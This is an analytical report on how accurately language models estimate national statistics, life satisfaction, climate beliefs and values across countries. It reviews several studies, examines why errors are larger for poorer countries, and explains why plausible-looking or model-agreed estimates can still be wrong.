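If the true figure is 5, an answer of 4 has an error of 0.2 and an answer of 10 has an error of 0.5. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and we can use it to compare errors on statistics in different units.

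The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. For example, an answer that is 54% of the true figure has an error of about 0.46. The average error rose from 0.346 in high-income countries to 0.480 in low-income ones. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions.

These averages mostly describe small, older models. Fifteen of the 20 were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the best model in the study had an average error of 0.19. Letting one model search the internet shrank its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Afolabi and colleagues show that a large difference between countries persists in 2026, but they didn't measure how far the estimates were from the true values, so we can't tell from their results how much the typical error has shrunk.

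### Ranking places without knowing the figures

A model can rank places correctly on a statistic without knowing the figure for any of them. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world. The models rated each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on measures such as infant mortality, population density and temperature.

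The researchers compared the ratings with real data using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put places in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation reached 0.89 for temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density. For infant mortality, even Llama 2 70B, the weakest of the five models, reached 0.68.

Like ordinary correlation, rank correlation ignores the size of errors. The ratings also weren't estimates of the number of deaths, but they show that models from 2023 could broadly distinguish places with better conditions from those with worse ones. This could help a model make a rough guess when it can't recall a figure.

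The models also tended to rank Africa and India too low on population density, and South and South-East Asia too low on infant mortality. Manvi and colleagues note that the same models could state the populations of African and Indian places when asked for the numbers. Recalling a figure and ranking places are therefore partly separate abilities, so testing one is a poor way to measure the other.

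The models also rated residents' intelligence, morality and attractiveness, for which no ground truth exists. These ratings tended to be higher where infant survival was better, with a correlation of up to 0.70. A language model's ranking can therefore follow wealth even when the question has no factual answer.

### Why official figures are hard to recall

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the form of publication. Official figures are usually in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose, so a figure can be public and still hardly appear in a model's training data.

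Other evidence supports part of this explanation. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia tables, on subjects such as sport, film and politics. Of the 34 models tested, the best without extended reasoning scored below 37%. Scores rose sharply when the models received the relevant Wikipedia page, so they could use the tables but had not retained the facts. However, the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of completing a list, because each question required several facts at once. The study also did not test the same facts in prose.

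PDFs can't be the main reason for the gap between countries. The statistics in the 54-country test came from World Bank and DHS databases, which anyone can use online without opening a PDF. American and British statistical offices also publish their figures in tables, yet the strongest models recall most of the ones in the test. The World Bank publishes its indicators for rich and poor countries in the same format, but Moayeri and colleagues found larger errors for poor countries.

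Repetition is a better explanation. Journalists, companies and students restate American and British statistics in many articles, while a figure from a Nigerian survey may appear in few places beyond the original report. Repetition would also explain why models can recall African capitals and presidents, which people mention often.

The amount of text about a country is too crude a measure of how often people repeat its statistics. The United States has a much larger online presence than the United Kingdom, but the models scored about the same on both. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between a country's population and the size of the errors. Recall probably depends on how often people restate the particular statistic. None of these researchers counted that, so the explanation remains a conjecture. They could test it by training models on the same figures in tables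 and in prose, varying the number of repetitions.

Outdated training text may also explain part of the gap. Afolabi and colleagues dismiss this possibility because models did no better on figures from Nigeria's 2006 census than on those from the 2024 survey. But only three questions used the census. AfroLlama-V1 dates from 2024, so it can't have learned from the 2024 survey's final report, which came out in 2025. More questions about older surveys would show how much of the gap is due to timing.

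### Little-covered places in the United States

Models also struggle with local statistics inside the United States. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. Some questions came from local news and Reddit discussions, and others from official statistics. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5% of the narrative questions correctly but only 12.8% of the numerical ones. Most of the other models scored below 8% on the numerical questions.

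The numerical questions were hard and strictly marked. An extended version of the paper, *LocalBench* (2025), lists statistics such as the share of cropland that farmers fertilised and the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. An answer had to be within 2% of the official figure, so if the average journey to work took 25 minutes, an answer of 26 counted as wrong. As with Nigeria, the scores show how rarely models recall the exact figure, but give little indication of how far off their answers are.

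Web search had mixed results, shown below as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Narrative, without search | Narrative, with search | Numbers, without search | Numbers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 35.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Search more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on numbers but lowered it on narrative questions. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a little on narrative questions and not at all on numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search gained 4.3 points over the same model without it. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points because they compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without search.

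Newer systems can do better when the figure is easy to find. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a model with web search estimated American economic statistics before and after their release. Its estimates of March inflation clustered around 2.6% before the release and moved to the official 3.3% afterwards. Many websites repeat the national inflation rate, so this result doesn't show that search would find the share of fertilised cropland in a rural county.

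Gao and colleagues drew their official statistics equally from urban, suburban and rural counties. They used only the 681 counties with complete data on all 34 of their measures, out of more than 3,000 in the country. This part of the test therefore left out counties with gaps in their statistics, where people might have most reason to ask a model.

*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a later study by two of the same researchers, compared urban and rural places using more than 12,000 questions. Models did better on urban areas when the questions came from local news, which fits the idea that models learn less about places with less coverage. They did worse on urban areas when the questions came from social media, which the researchers attribute to slang and more complicated conversations in dense cities. A city can therefore be hard for a model to describe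 accurately even when plenty has been written about it.

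## How accuracy on attitudes and well-being varies between countries

Nigeria's fertility rate is published, but a model has to infer how satisfied a particular Nigerian is with life. Researchers have compared many thousands of such inferences with surveys. Most of these comparisons show larger errors for poorer countries where fewer people use the internet, but which country has the largest errors depends on the model and the question.

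### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. They wrote a profile of each person that included their country and their answers to up to 46 questions about matters such as income, health, religion and trust in the police. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) then estimated how satisfied each person was with life.

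The researchers compared the language models with a linear regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight. They fitted the regression to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 20%, where its mean absolute error was 1.37 points. The error was 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, with Claude in between. All the methods were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and most accurate for people who answered 6 to 8, and this pattern was strongest for the language models.

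A preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each set of answers.

| Source | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 |

The models' answers had only 47% to 59% of the real spread. Even the best predictions for individuals vary less than the real answers, because they leave out whatever the profile can't explain. If profiles accounted for 40% of the variance in life satisfaction, the best predictions would have √0.4, or about 63%, of the real standard deviation. The table alone is therefore weak evidence against the models.

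The models also weighted the characteristics wrongly. In the survey, people who feel free to run their own lives are much more satisfied, and satisfaction rises steeply with income. The models underestimated both effects. They overestimated the benefits of education and of valuing democracy, as well as the harm done by unemployment and poor health.

### Flattened differences between countries

The researchers next estimated country effects, meaning how much more or less satisfied people in each country are than Americans with similar incomes, health, schooling and other characteristics. In the survey, these effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were the least satisfied.

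The models' country effects were mostly within 0.5 points of zero, and Llama's mostly within 0.2. The models gave the three Latin American countries effects near or below zero, and placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average.

A model's guesses about individuals unavoidably vary less than people's real answers, but this need not make its country averages wrong. A model that knew how satisfied Ethiopians are on average could get that average right even if it couldn't tell one Ethiopian from another.

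The models also missed that life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones. All four predicted nearly the same slope for both groups, so they underestimated the effect of income in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones.

### Links with development and internet use

Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the errors across countries partly to the models' training text, which comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places with good internet access. In their analysis, errors were smaller in countries with a higher GDP per person, more internet users and a higher Human Development Index (a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy). Errors were larger where incomes were more unequal.

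However, the analysis behind this finding is indirect. The researchers predicted the size of each error from the respondent's characteristics, then averaged these predicted errors by country. Suppose a model is off by 2.5 points for people in poor health and 1.5 points for everyone else, regardless of country. If 10% of people in one country and 40% in another are in poor health, the average errors are 1.6 and 1.9. The estimates are less accurate for the second country, but training the model on more text about that country wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

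A further analysis examined the country effects that individual characteristics don't explain. These effects varied with countries' level of development for GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama, but hardly at all for Claude. The article's main text describes them as effects on predicted satisfaction, while the figure caption describes them as effects on the size of the error, so it's unclear which of the two varies with development.

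The researchers didn't measure how much text about each country the models were trained on. Internet use is a reasonable stand-in, but it also rises with income, health and schooling, any of which might make a population easier to predict.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

The study also tested a second possible cause, that models may treat two things as alike because people describe them in similar words. The researchers invented facts so that no model could already have learned them. In one scenario, they put fabricated research papers into the prompt that linked daily unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. They then gave the models real survey profiles with one invented detail added.

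They placed five more details between these two, ordered by similarity in wording: hearing messages from mythical beings, detecting whispers from fairy friends, sensing the secrets of legendary beings, befriending creatures that speak riddles, and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The fabricated papers covered none of the five, so a model that applied the findings only to the things studied would change its estimates for unicorn voices and dinosaurs but not for these.

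The estimates of GPT-4o mini and Gemma changed smoothly from one end of the list to the other. Llama's estimates showed a weaker, noisier version of this pattern, and Claude's barely differed from those it gave without the papers. When the researchers swapped the findings, so that dinosaurs raised satisfaction, the slopes reversed. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope. The three other scenarios used details such as driving a laughing car and wearing clothes made of moondust.

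These controls make it fairly clear that some of the models extended the findings to things with similar descriptions. This may not have been a mistake, since a person who accepted that unicorn voices make people happier would probably expect fairy whispers to help too.

The experiment also shows how models generalise from a prompt, but the country errors arose without any fabricated papers. Claude hardly generalised, yet it still understated the differences between countries and overestimated life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa. Generalising from similar wording may contribute to such errors in other models, but it can't fully explain the errors.

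### One true sentence about Africa

The models consistently overestimated life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa, especially in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. To see whether information could correct this, the researchers told Claude that Sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. They compared its estimates with and without this sentence for those four countries, five in Latin America, and five others, including Germany and Japan.

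Without the sentence, Claude's country effects for the four African countries were about the same as for the United States, or higher. With it, all four fell significantly below the United States and the errors shrank substantially, but the estimates were still too high.

The sentence also changed the errors for Latin America and the other countries, although it didn't mention them, and altered how much weight Claude gave to individual characteristics. The researchers treat these changes as unintended side effects and warn that a correction for one region can distort estimates elsewhere. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, since a sentence that ranks Africa below "many other regions" also gives information about those regions.

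A bigger limitation for users is that the researchers chose the sentence after comparing the models with a survey, so they knew which region needed correcting and in which direction. Someone estimating life satisfaction in a country without a survey would not know this, although results from neighbouring countries might suggest a similar correction.

### How fair the test was

The regression had a large advantage over the language models because it was fitted to about 51,000 real answers to the same question in the same 64 countries, while the models were given none of those answers. This advantage is a good reason to use a regression where a survey exists, but it doesn't show which method would be more accurate in a country without one. A fairer test would fit the regression without data from some countries, then compare how well each method predicts the answers there.

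Absolute error also makes countries where people's answers vary more look harder to predict, even if a model knows just as much about them. Suppose that half the people in one country answer 6 and half answer 8, while in another half answer 4 and half answer 8. A model that gives everyone their country's exact average has an error of 1 in the first country and 2 in the second. This probably affects the comparison between rich and poor countries. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites research showing that the spread of life satisfaction narrows as economies grow. Comparing each model with the regression country by country would help to separate the effect of this spread from differences in what the model knows.

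The flattened country effects don't have this problem, because they concern averages. They are the better evidence that the models misjudged particular countries.

Another flaw probably made the models look more accurate than they were. The survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, but the prompt asked for an answer from 0 to 10. A model that used the prompt's scale correctly would give 0 for someone who answered 1 in the survey, and about 6.7 for someone who answered 7. The mismatch should have lowered the estimates most for the least satisfied people. The models still overestimated satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the mismatch can't explain that error and may have hidden some of it.

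All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was the most capable of its time. In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a similar test on six newer models with 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories, using the 1-to-10 scale throughout. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Plus had only 40% to 47% of the spread of the real answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions had 76%. Powdthavee had turned reasoning off for the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models but left Gemini on its default setting, so the difference may not come from the models. Predictions from regressions also had less spread than the real answers.

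The newer models got the overall effect of income roughly right. Each step up the ten-step income scale was associated with a rise of 0.22 points in actual life satisfaction and 0.24 to 0.28 points in the models' estimates. But the 2025 study compared people who were alike in other respects and this one didn't, so the result doesn't show that newer models have overcome the earlier error. Powdthavee also didn't examine whether the models got each country's average right, so we don't know whether they still overestimate Ethiopia's.

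In the follow-up, Powdthavee left Iraq out of the main comparison between countries because many Iraqi respondents had given almost identical answers to the questions about income and life satisfaction, a very unusual pattern. Iraq was one of the three least satisfied countries in the 2025 study. If its survey data are faulty, some of the models' apparent error for Iraq comes from the survey.

### Beliefs about climate action in 125 countries

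Language models came closer to the accuracy of a regression in a test that scored national averages. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used a Gallup survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked whether respondents would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. In Argentina, for example, 62% were willing, but the average guess was about 38%. Across all the countries, the guesses were 29 percentage points too low.

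Four language models estimated the average guess in each country. With full information about a country, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, about the same as a linear regression using the same information (4.8). Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7.0, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8.

This comparison is fairer to the models than the one in the well-being study. The researchers trained the regression on 80% of the countries and tested it on the others, so it had no answers from the test countries. Claude matched the regression without being given any examples.

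Claude might still have learned the survey's results in training, since they came out in early 2024, before its training ended. The researchers consider this unlikely because the national figures appeared only in a graphic and on an interactive website. Gemini did worst even though its training ended last.

All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in those with fewer internet users. National income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in errors between countries, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. Because the study scored averages rather than individual answers, a wider spread of answers in poor countries can't easily explain the lower accuracy there. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so a country's income doesn't predict well how accurate its estimate will be.

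### What the supplied survey data contributed

Claude's best results depended on real data from the same survey. The "full information" prompt included the share of people in each country who were willing to contribute, along with facts such as average age, GDP and temperature. The researchers varied the information they supplied, and the table shows the average error in percentage points for two versions of the prompt.

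| Model | Country name only | Country name and actual willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Claude and Llama used the willingness figure well, estimating that people's guesses would fall far below it. Accurate local data made the estimates from GPT-4o mini and Gemini worse. These two models stayed too close to the figure and, with full information, put the average shortfall in people's guesses at about 15 points, when it was 29.

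When given only a country's name, Claude missed by 7.6 points, about the same as using the worldwide average for every country. The regression explained 59% of the variance between countries and missed by 4.8 points, so using the worldwide average would miss by roughly 4.8 / √(1 − 0.59) = 7.5 points. The calculation is approximate because the two figures come from slightly different sets of countries. The comparison suggests that Claude's estimates captured the general level of these beliefs but that the country's name added little.

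With the willingness figure, Claude missed by 5.4 points, which is better than the simple rule of subtracting 29 points from willingness in every country. That rule would miss by about 7 points, judging by how much the real shortfall varies. It is less certain how much Claude relied on the figure. Removing it from the full prompt raised Claude's error by 1.5 points, but replacing it with a false value raised the error by only 0.8, an increase that could be due to chance.

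Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using models as an alternative to surveys in rich countries and as a complement to them for underrepresented populations. The need for willingness data limits both uses. Countries that have these data have already run a survey on the subject and could have added the second question at little extra cost. Other countries would have to rely on the less accurate estimates.

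### Values in 59 countries

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) covered more than life satisfaction and beliefs about climate action, testing nine open models on 160 questions from the World Values Survey in 59 countries. They described a group to the model, such as young women in Iraq, and compared the probability it gave to each answer with the share of people in that group who chose it. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

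Scores were generally higher for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Most of the models scored higher for countries with higher GDP per person, more internet use and better government. The main patterns also appeared in a second international survey.

Average scores also differed between models, ranging from 0.54 to 0.74, while for any one model the standard deviation between countries was only 3% to 5% of its average. Scores varied most across countries for the large Qwen2.5-72B and least for the small ChatGLM3-6B. GLM-4-9B had the highest average score, but its scores were among the less even across countries.

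GLM-4-9B's estimates for Iraq show how a model can miss a country's distinctive views. More than 95% of Iraqis trust their families completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model estimated around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis' answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

Jian and colleagues also gave the models the same group's real answers to three related questions. This improved accuracy for almost every model and usually made it more even across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the relative variation fell by almost half. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that simulated people based on real combinations of values also improved national estimates, particularly for countries whose values models represent poorly.

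Changing the language of the prompt had less consistent effects. Asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it gave security 79%, much closer to the 90% of Jordanians who chose it. But Arabic prompts made the Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries.

The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores say little about how large the gaps are in current systems.

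### A frontier model in Singapore

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, on Singapore. They described each of 2,012 survey respondents using 14 facts, such as age, religion, ethnicity and occupation, and had the model answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics 30 times per person. They tried asking the questions in small batches and all together. The results were similar, so the table shows only those from the small batches.

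| Statement or behaviour | Scale | Survey average | GPT-5.4 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees | 0–2 (agree) | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Immigration strengthens cultural diversity | 0–2 (agree) | 1.20 | 1.94 |
| Divorce | 1–10 (justifiable) | 4.14 | 6.02 |
| Homosexuality | 1–10 (justifiable) | 3.38 | 5.05 |
| Euthanasia | 1–10 (justifiable) | 4.06 | 4.34 |
| Benefit fraud | 1–10 (justifiable) | 2.51 | 1.00 |

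The averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, a result Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. This is a large error for a national average, since the survey's sampling error with 2,012 respondents is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Singapore doesn't accept refugees, so its residents had good reason to disagree with the statement about asylum. GPT-5.4's answer would fit many other countries better.

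The simulated people's answers also varied far too little. They had only 23% or 24% of the spread of real people's answers, and on eight of the 27 questions nearly all the simulated people gave the same answer. For example, every simulated Singaporean said that theft and bribery are never justifiable, while some real Singaporeans were more lenient.

A frontier model can give poor estimates even for a rich, well-connected country like Singapore. But the study had no comparison country, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 does worse on Singapore than on the United States, or whether it would do worse still on Ethiopia.

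### Which gaps recur

Accuracy tends to be lower in poorer and less connected countries in all three large comparisons, which cover well-being, climate and values. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because two use the same round of the World Values Survey, and the well-being and climate studies both included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one survey, though, because it also appears in the Gallup data.

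The places with the smallest and largest errors change from model to model. The table shows the results for life satisfaction by country, after adjusting for individual characteristics, and for climate beliefs by continent.

| Subject | Model | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | GPT-4o mini | Netherlands | Ethiopia |
| Life satisfaction | Llama 3.3 70B | Netherlands | Ethiopia |
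| Life satisfaction | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Malaysia | Ethiopia |
| Life satisfaction | Gemma 3 27B | Iraq | Mexico |
| Climate beliefs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Europe | Asia |
| Climate beliefs | Llama 4 Maverick | Europe and Africa | South America |

Gemma's result probably reflects its general tendency to give low estimates. Its estimates of life satisfaction averaged one point below the survey results, so they were close in Iraq, where people are unusually dissatisfied, and far off in Mexico, where people are unusually satisfied. A small error for a country can therefore be a coincidence, and doesn't show that the model has much accurate information about the people there.

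Accuracy also depends on the subject. GPT-5.4's standardised errors for Singapore were about twice as large on immigration as on ethics when it answered in small batches. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with a simple benchmark based on how people in the same demographic group usually answer. The best model only equalled this benchmark on an American survey, and all the models fell 14 to 22 percentage points below it on World Values Survey questions when giving a single answer. The two surveys ask different questions, so the difference in results doesn't reflect country alone.

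Wealth and internet use may predict a model's accuracy partly because they track how far a country's answers are from the model's default answers. This would explain why models put life satisfaction too low in Latin America and too high in Sub-Saharan Africa, and why they can do badly on Singapore. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether national income still predicts a model's errors among countries whose real answers are equally far from the model's default. If it doesn't, estimates should be fairly good for a poor country with typical views and bad for a rich country with unusual ones.

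## Superficial coherence in wrong estimates

An estimate is superficially coherent when it is internally consistent and fits familiar patterns but does not match the facts about the population. An estimate close to a model's default answer usually looks reasonable, even for a country where it is badly wrong.

Suppose a model estimates that women in a hypothetical country had an average of 5.2 children in 2010, 4.7 in 2017 and 4.2 in 2024. It attributes the decline to girls staying in school longer and more couples using contraception. The figures fall steadily, the explanation fits them, and many real countries have followed the same path. A new survey then finds that the rate is still 5.2. A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the answer alone, because it describes what usually happens and this country is an exception.

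Superficially coherent errors overlap with hallucination, which usually means content that a model makes up and presents as fact, such as a nonexistent journal article. But made-up content can be absurd, and a model can produce a superficially coherent error without making anything up, by applying a sound general rule to a country that is an exception. A stereotype, or generalised belief about a group, is one of the patterns that a wrong estimate may fit. An ordinary slip, such as 51 children per woman instead of 5.1, fits no pattern, so readers tend to catch it.

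### When a plausible estimate is evidence

Looking plausible counts in an estimate's favour only if wrong estimates look plausible less often than right ones. Let R be the share of right estimates that look plausible, and W the share of wrong ones that do. If a reader starts with even odds that an estimate is right and then sees that it looks plausible, the chance that it is right becomes

R / (R + W)

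The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Case | R | W | Chance that a plausible estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors usually look odd | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Errors usually look plausible | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The population is unusual | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Plausibility is strong evidence that an estimate is right when wrong estimates usually look odd. But if 95% of right estimates and 90% of wrong ones look plausible, looking plausible raises an estimate's chance of being right only from 50% to 51%. Passing ten independent checks of this kind would raise it only to 63%. Failing a single check is more informative, since it lowers the chance from 50% to 33%.

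The last row describes a population whose true figures look wrong to an outsider. For example, a correct estimate of life satisfaction in Mexico may seem too high. If an estimate for such a population looks plausible to an outsider, that is a reason to doubt it.

A high share of language models' wrong estimates probably look plausible. A clerk who mistypes a figure is as likely to produce a strange number as a sensible one, but a model that lacks a fact tends to produce a common, generic continuation, which is close to what a reader would expect. Readers also get many of their expectations from the same kinds of text as the model.

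Familiar patterns usually hold, so for an ordinary country it is reasonable to start with better than even odds that an estimate following them is close. But a reader who has already allowed for the pattern learns almost nothing more from seeing that the model followed it, since the model would probably have done so anyway.

### Whether coherence indicates truth

Philosophers have long debated whether the coherence of a set of reports, meaning how well they fit together, is a reason to believe them. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because witnesses giving false reports would be very unlikely to choose the same story out of so many.

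Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, explain that this argument requires independent sources that are at least partly reliable. In their example, one witness reports that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but their coherence adds no support to the story if the witnesses conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest.

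In the simplest version of their model, n equally reliable sources all report the same claim, and the probability that it is true is

a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ)

Here a is the probability that the claim is true before any source reports it, and x is how often a source reports the claim when it is false, divided by how often it does so when the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a country's fertility rate is above 5, a is 20%, and each source is twice as likely to report the claim when it is true as when it is false, so x is 0.5. One report raises the probability to 33%, three independent reports raise it to 67%, and five raise it to 89%. If two of the three sources copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the probability is 33%. If x is 1, the sources are no better than guessing, and the probability stays at 20% however many agree.

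The debate came to center on whether agreement between independent witnesses can justify belief when no single report has any credibility. Laurence BonJour had argued that enough agreement can. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it can't, and sketches the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. If the reports are independent and each is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, then any combination of them is also as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. Coherence can therefore support a claim only if the individual reports already have some credibility.

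Some philosophers accept the proof but resist the conclusion that coherence is no guide to truth. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that people who base justification on coherence can still allow individual beliefs some credibility. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) argues that the theorems have limits. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, treats coherence as a rule of thumb for people with partial knowledge and compares how well different measures of it work.

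These replies may defend the role of coherence in a general theory of justified belief, but they don't help much with a model's figures for a little-known country. The figures in one answer are like witnesses who have conferred, because the same model wrote them all and based each new sentence on the ones before it. If nobody has tested the model on a population, the user also doesn't know whether it has any credibility there for coherence to strengthen.

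### Agreement between models

A user who distrusts one model can ask several, but their agreement counts as confirmation only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this for forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters in earlier research. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

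√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

At the models' average error correlation of 0.77, consulting three models instead of one removes only 8% of the error. It would remove 32% if the correlation were 0.2, and 42% if the errors were independent. Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from events that surprise all forecasters, rather than from what the models have in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. This happened considerably more often with accurate models, and with models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

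Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When judgements were measured from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this reduces the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. In the actual tests, pairing different families had a small and inconsistent effect on this false agreement. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore matter more than choosing one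 from another company.

Gorbett and colleagues show that checking a model for contradictions does not catch all of its errors. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. But if it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and look like knowledge from the outside. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, and the rest were consistent errors.

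Asking one model to play many people can also produce misleading agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In the fairest comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups by 34 to 44 percentage points, and their consensus did not indicate that they had found the right answer.

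However, in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), different models playing the same security experts rarely gave similar answers, and they agreed with one another no more than with the six human experts. Such disagreement is a useful warning, since at most one of two conflicting figures can be right. None of these studies tested figures about populations, so it is unknown how much to discount agreement between models on, say, Ethiopia's average life satisfaction. The discount should be larger where the models probably learned from the same few sources.

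### One assumption per country

A model can simulate thousands of people in a country from a single idea of what the country is like. This happened in Wang's study of the European Social Survey, where adding the country's name to a short profile raised the typical correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

The country name alone produced the same 0.52, while the full profile of 20 personal facts produced only 0.44. Adding a person's education, work and income widened the differences between the simulated countries but made the country averages match the real pattern less well, even though a detailed profile looks more convincing than a bare country name.

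Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real ones. The typical correlation was at most 0.03, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles did contain some predictive information. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found a related lack of detail in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Its answers matched the opinions of its six closest countries about equally well, which suggests that it had learned an average of those countries' views more than the views of each one.

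The small models in the European study ranked countries moderately well but estimated national averages that were too high or too low. Wang compared Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with averaging the survey results of a country's regional neighbours, a method that uses no language model. Error is expressed as a share of the length of the answer scale.

| Method | Typical correlation with country averages | Typical error |
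|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the full profile | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Neighbours plus national income | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, these errors would be about 1.8, 0.6 and 0.5 points. The neighbours' average was closer than the model's answer on 41 of the 42 questions. The model's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, ranging from 0.36 scale points too high in Finland to 1.40 in Bulgaria.

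Pooling all the questions into one calculation would have hidden much of this. The pooled correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.82, while the typical correlation for a single question was little more than half that. Some questions use a scale from 0 to 10 and others a scale from 1 to 4, so a model can score well on the pooled measure just by giving larger numbers on longer scales.

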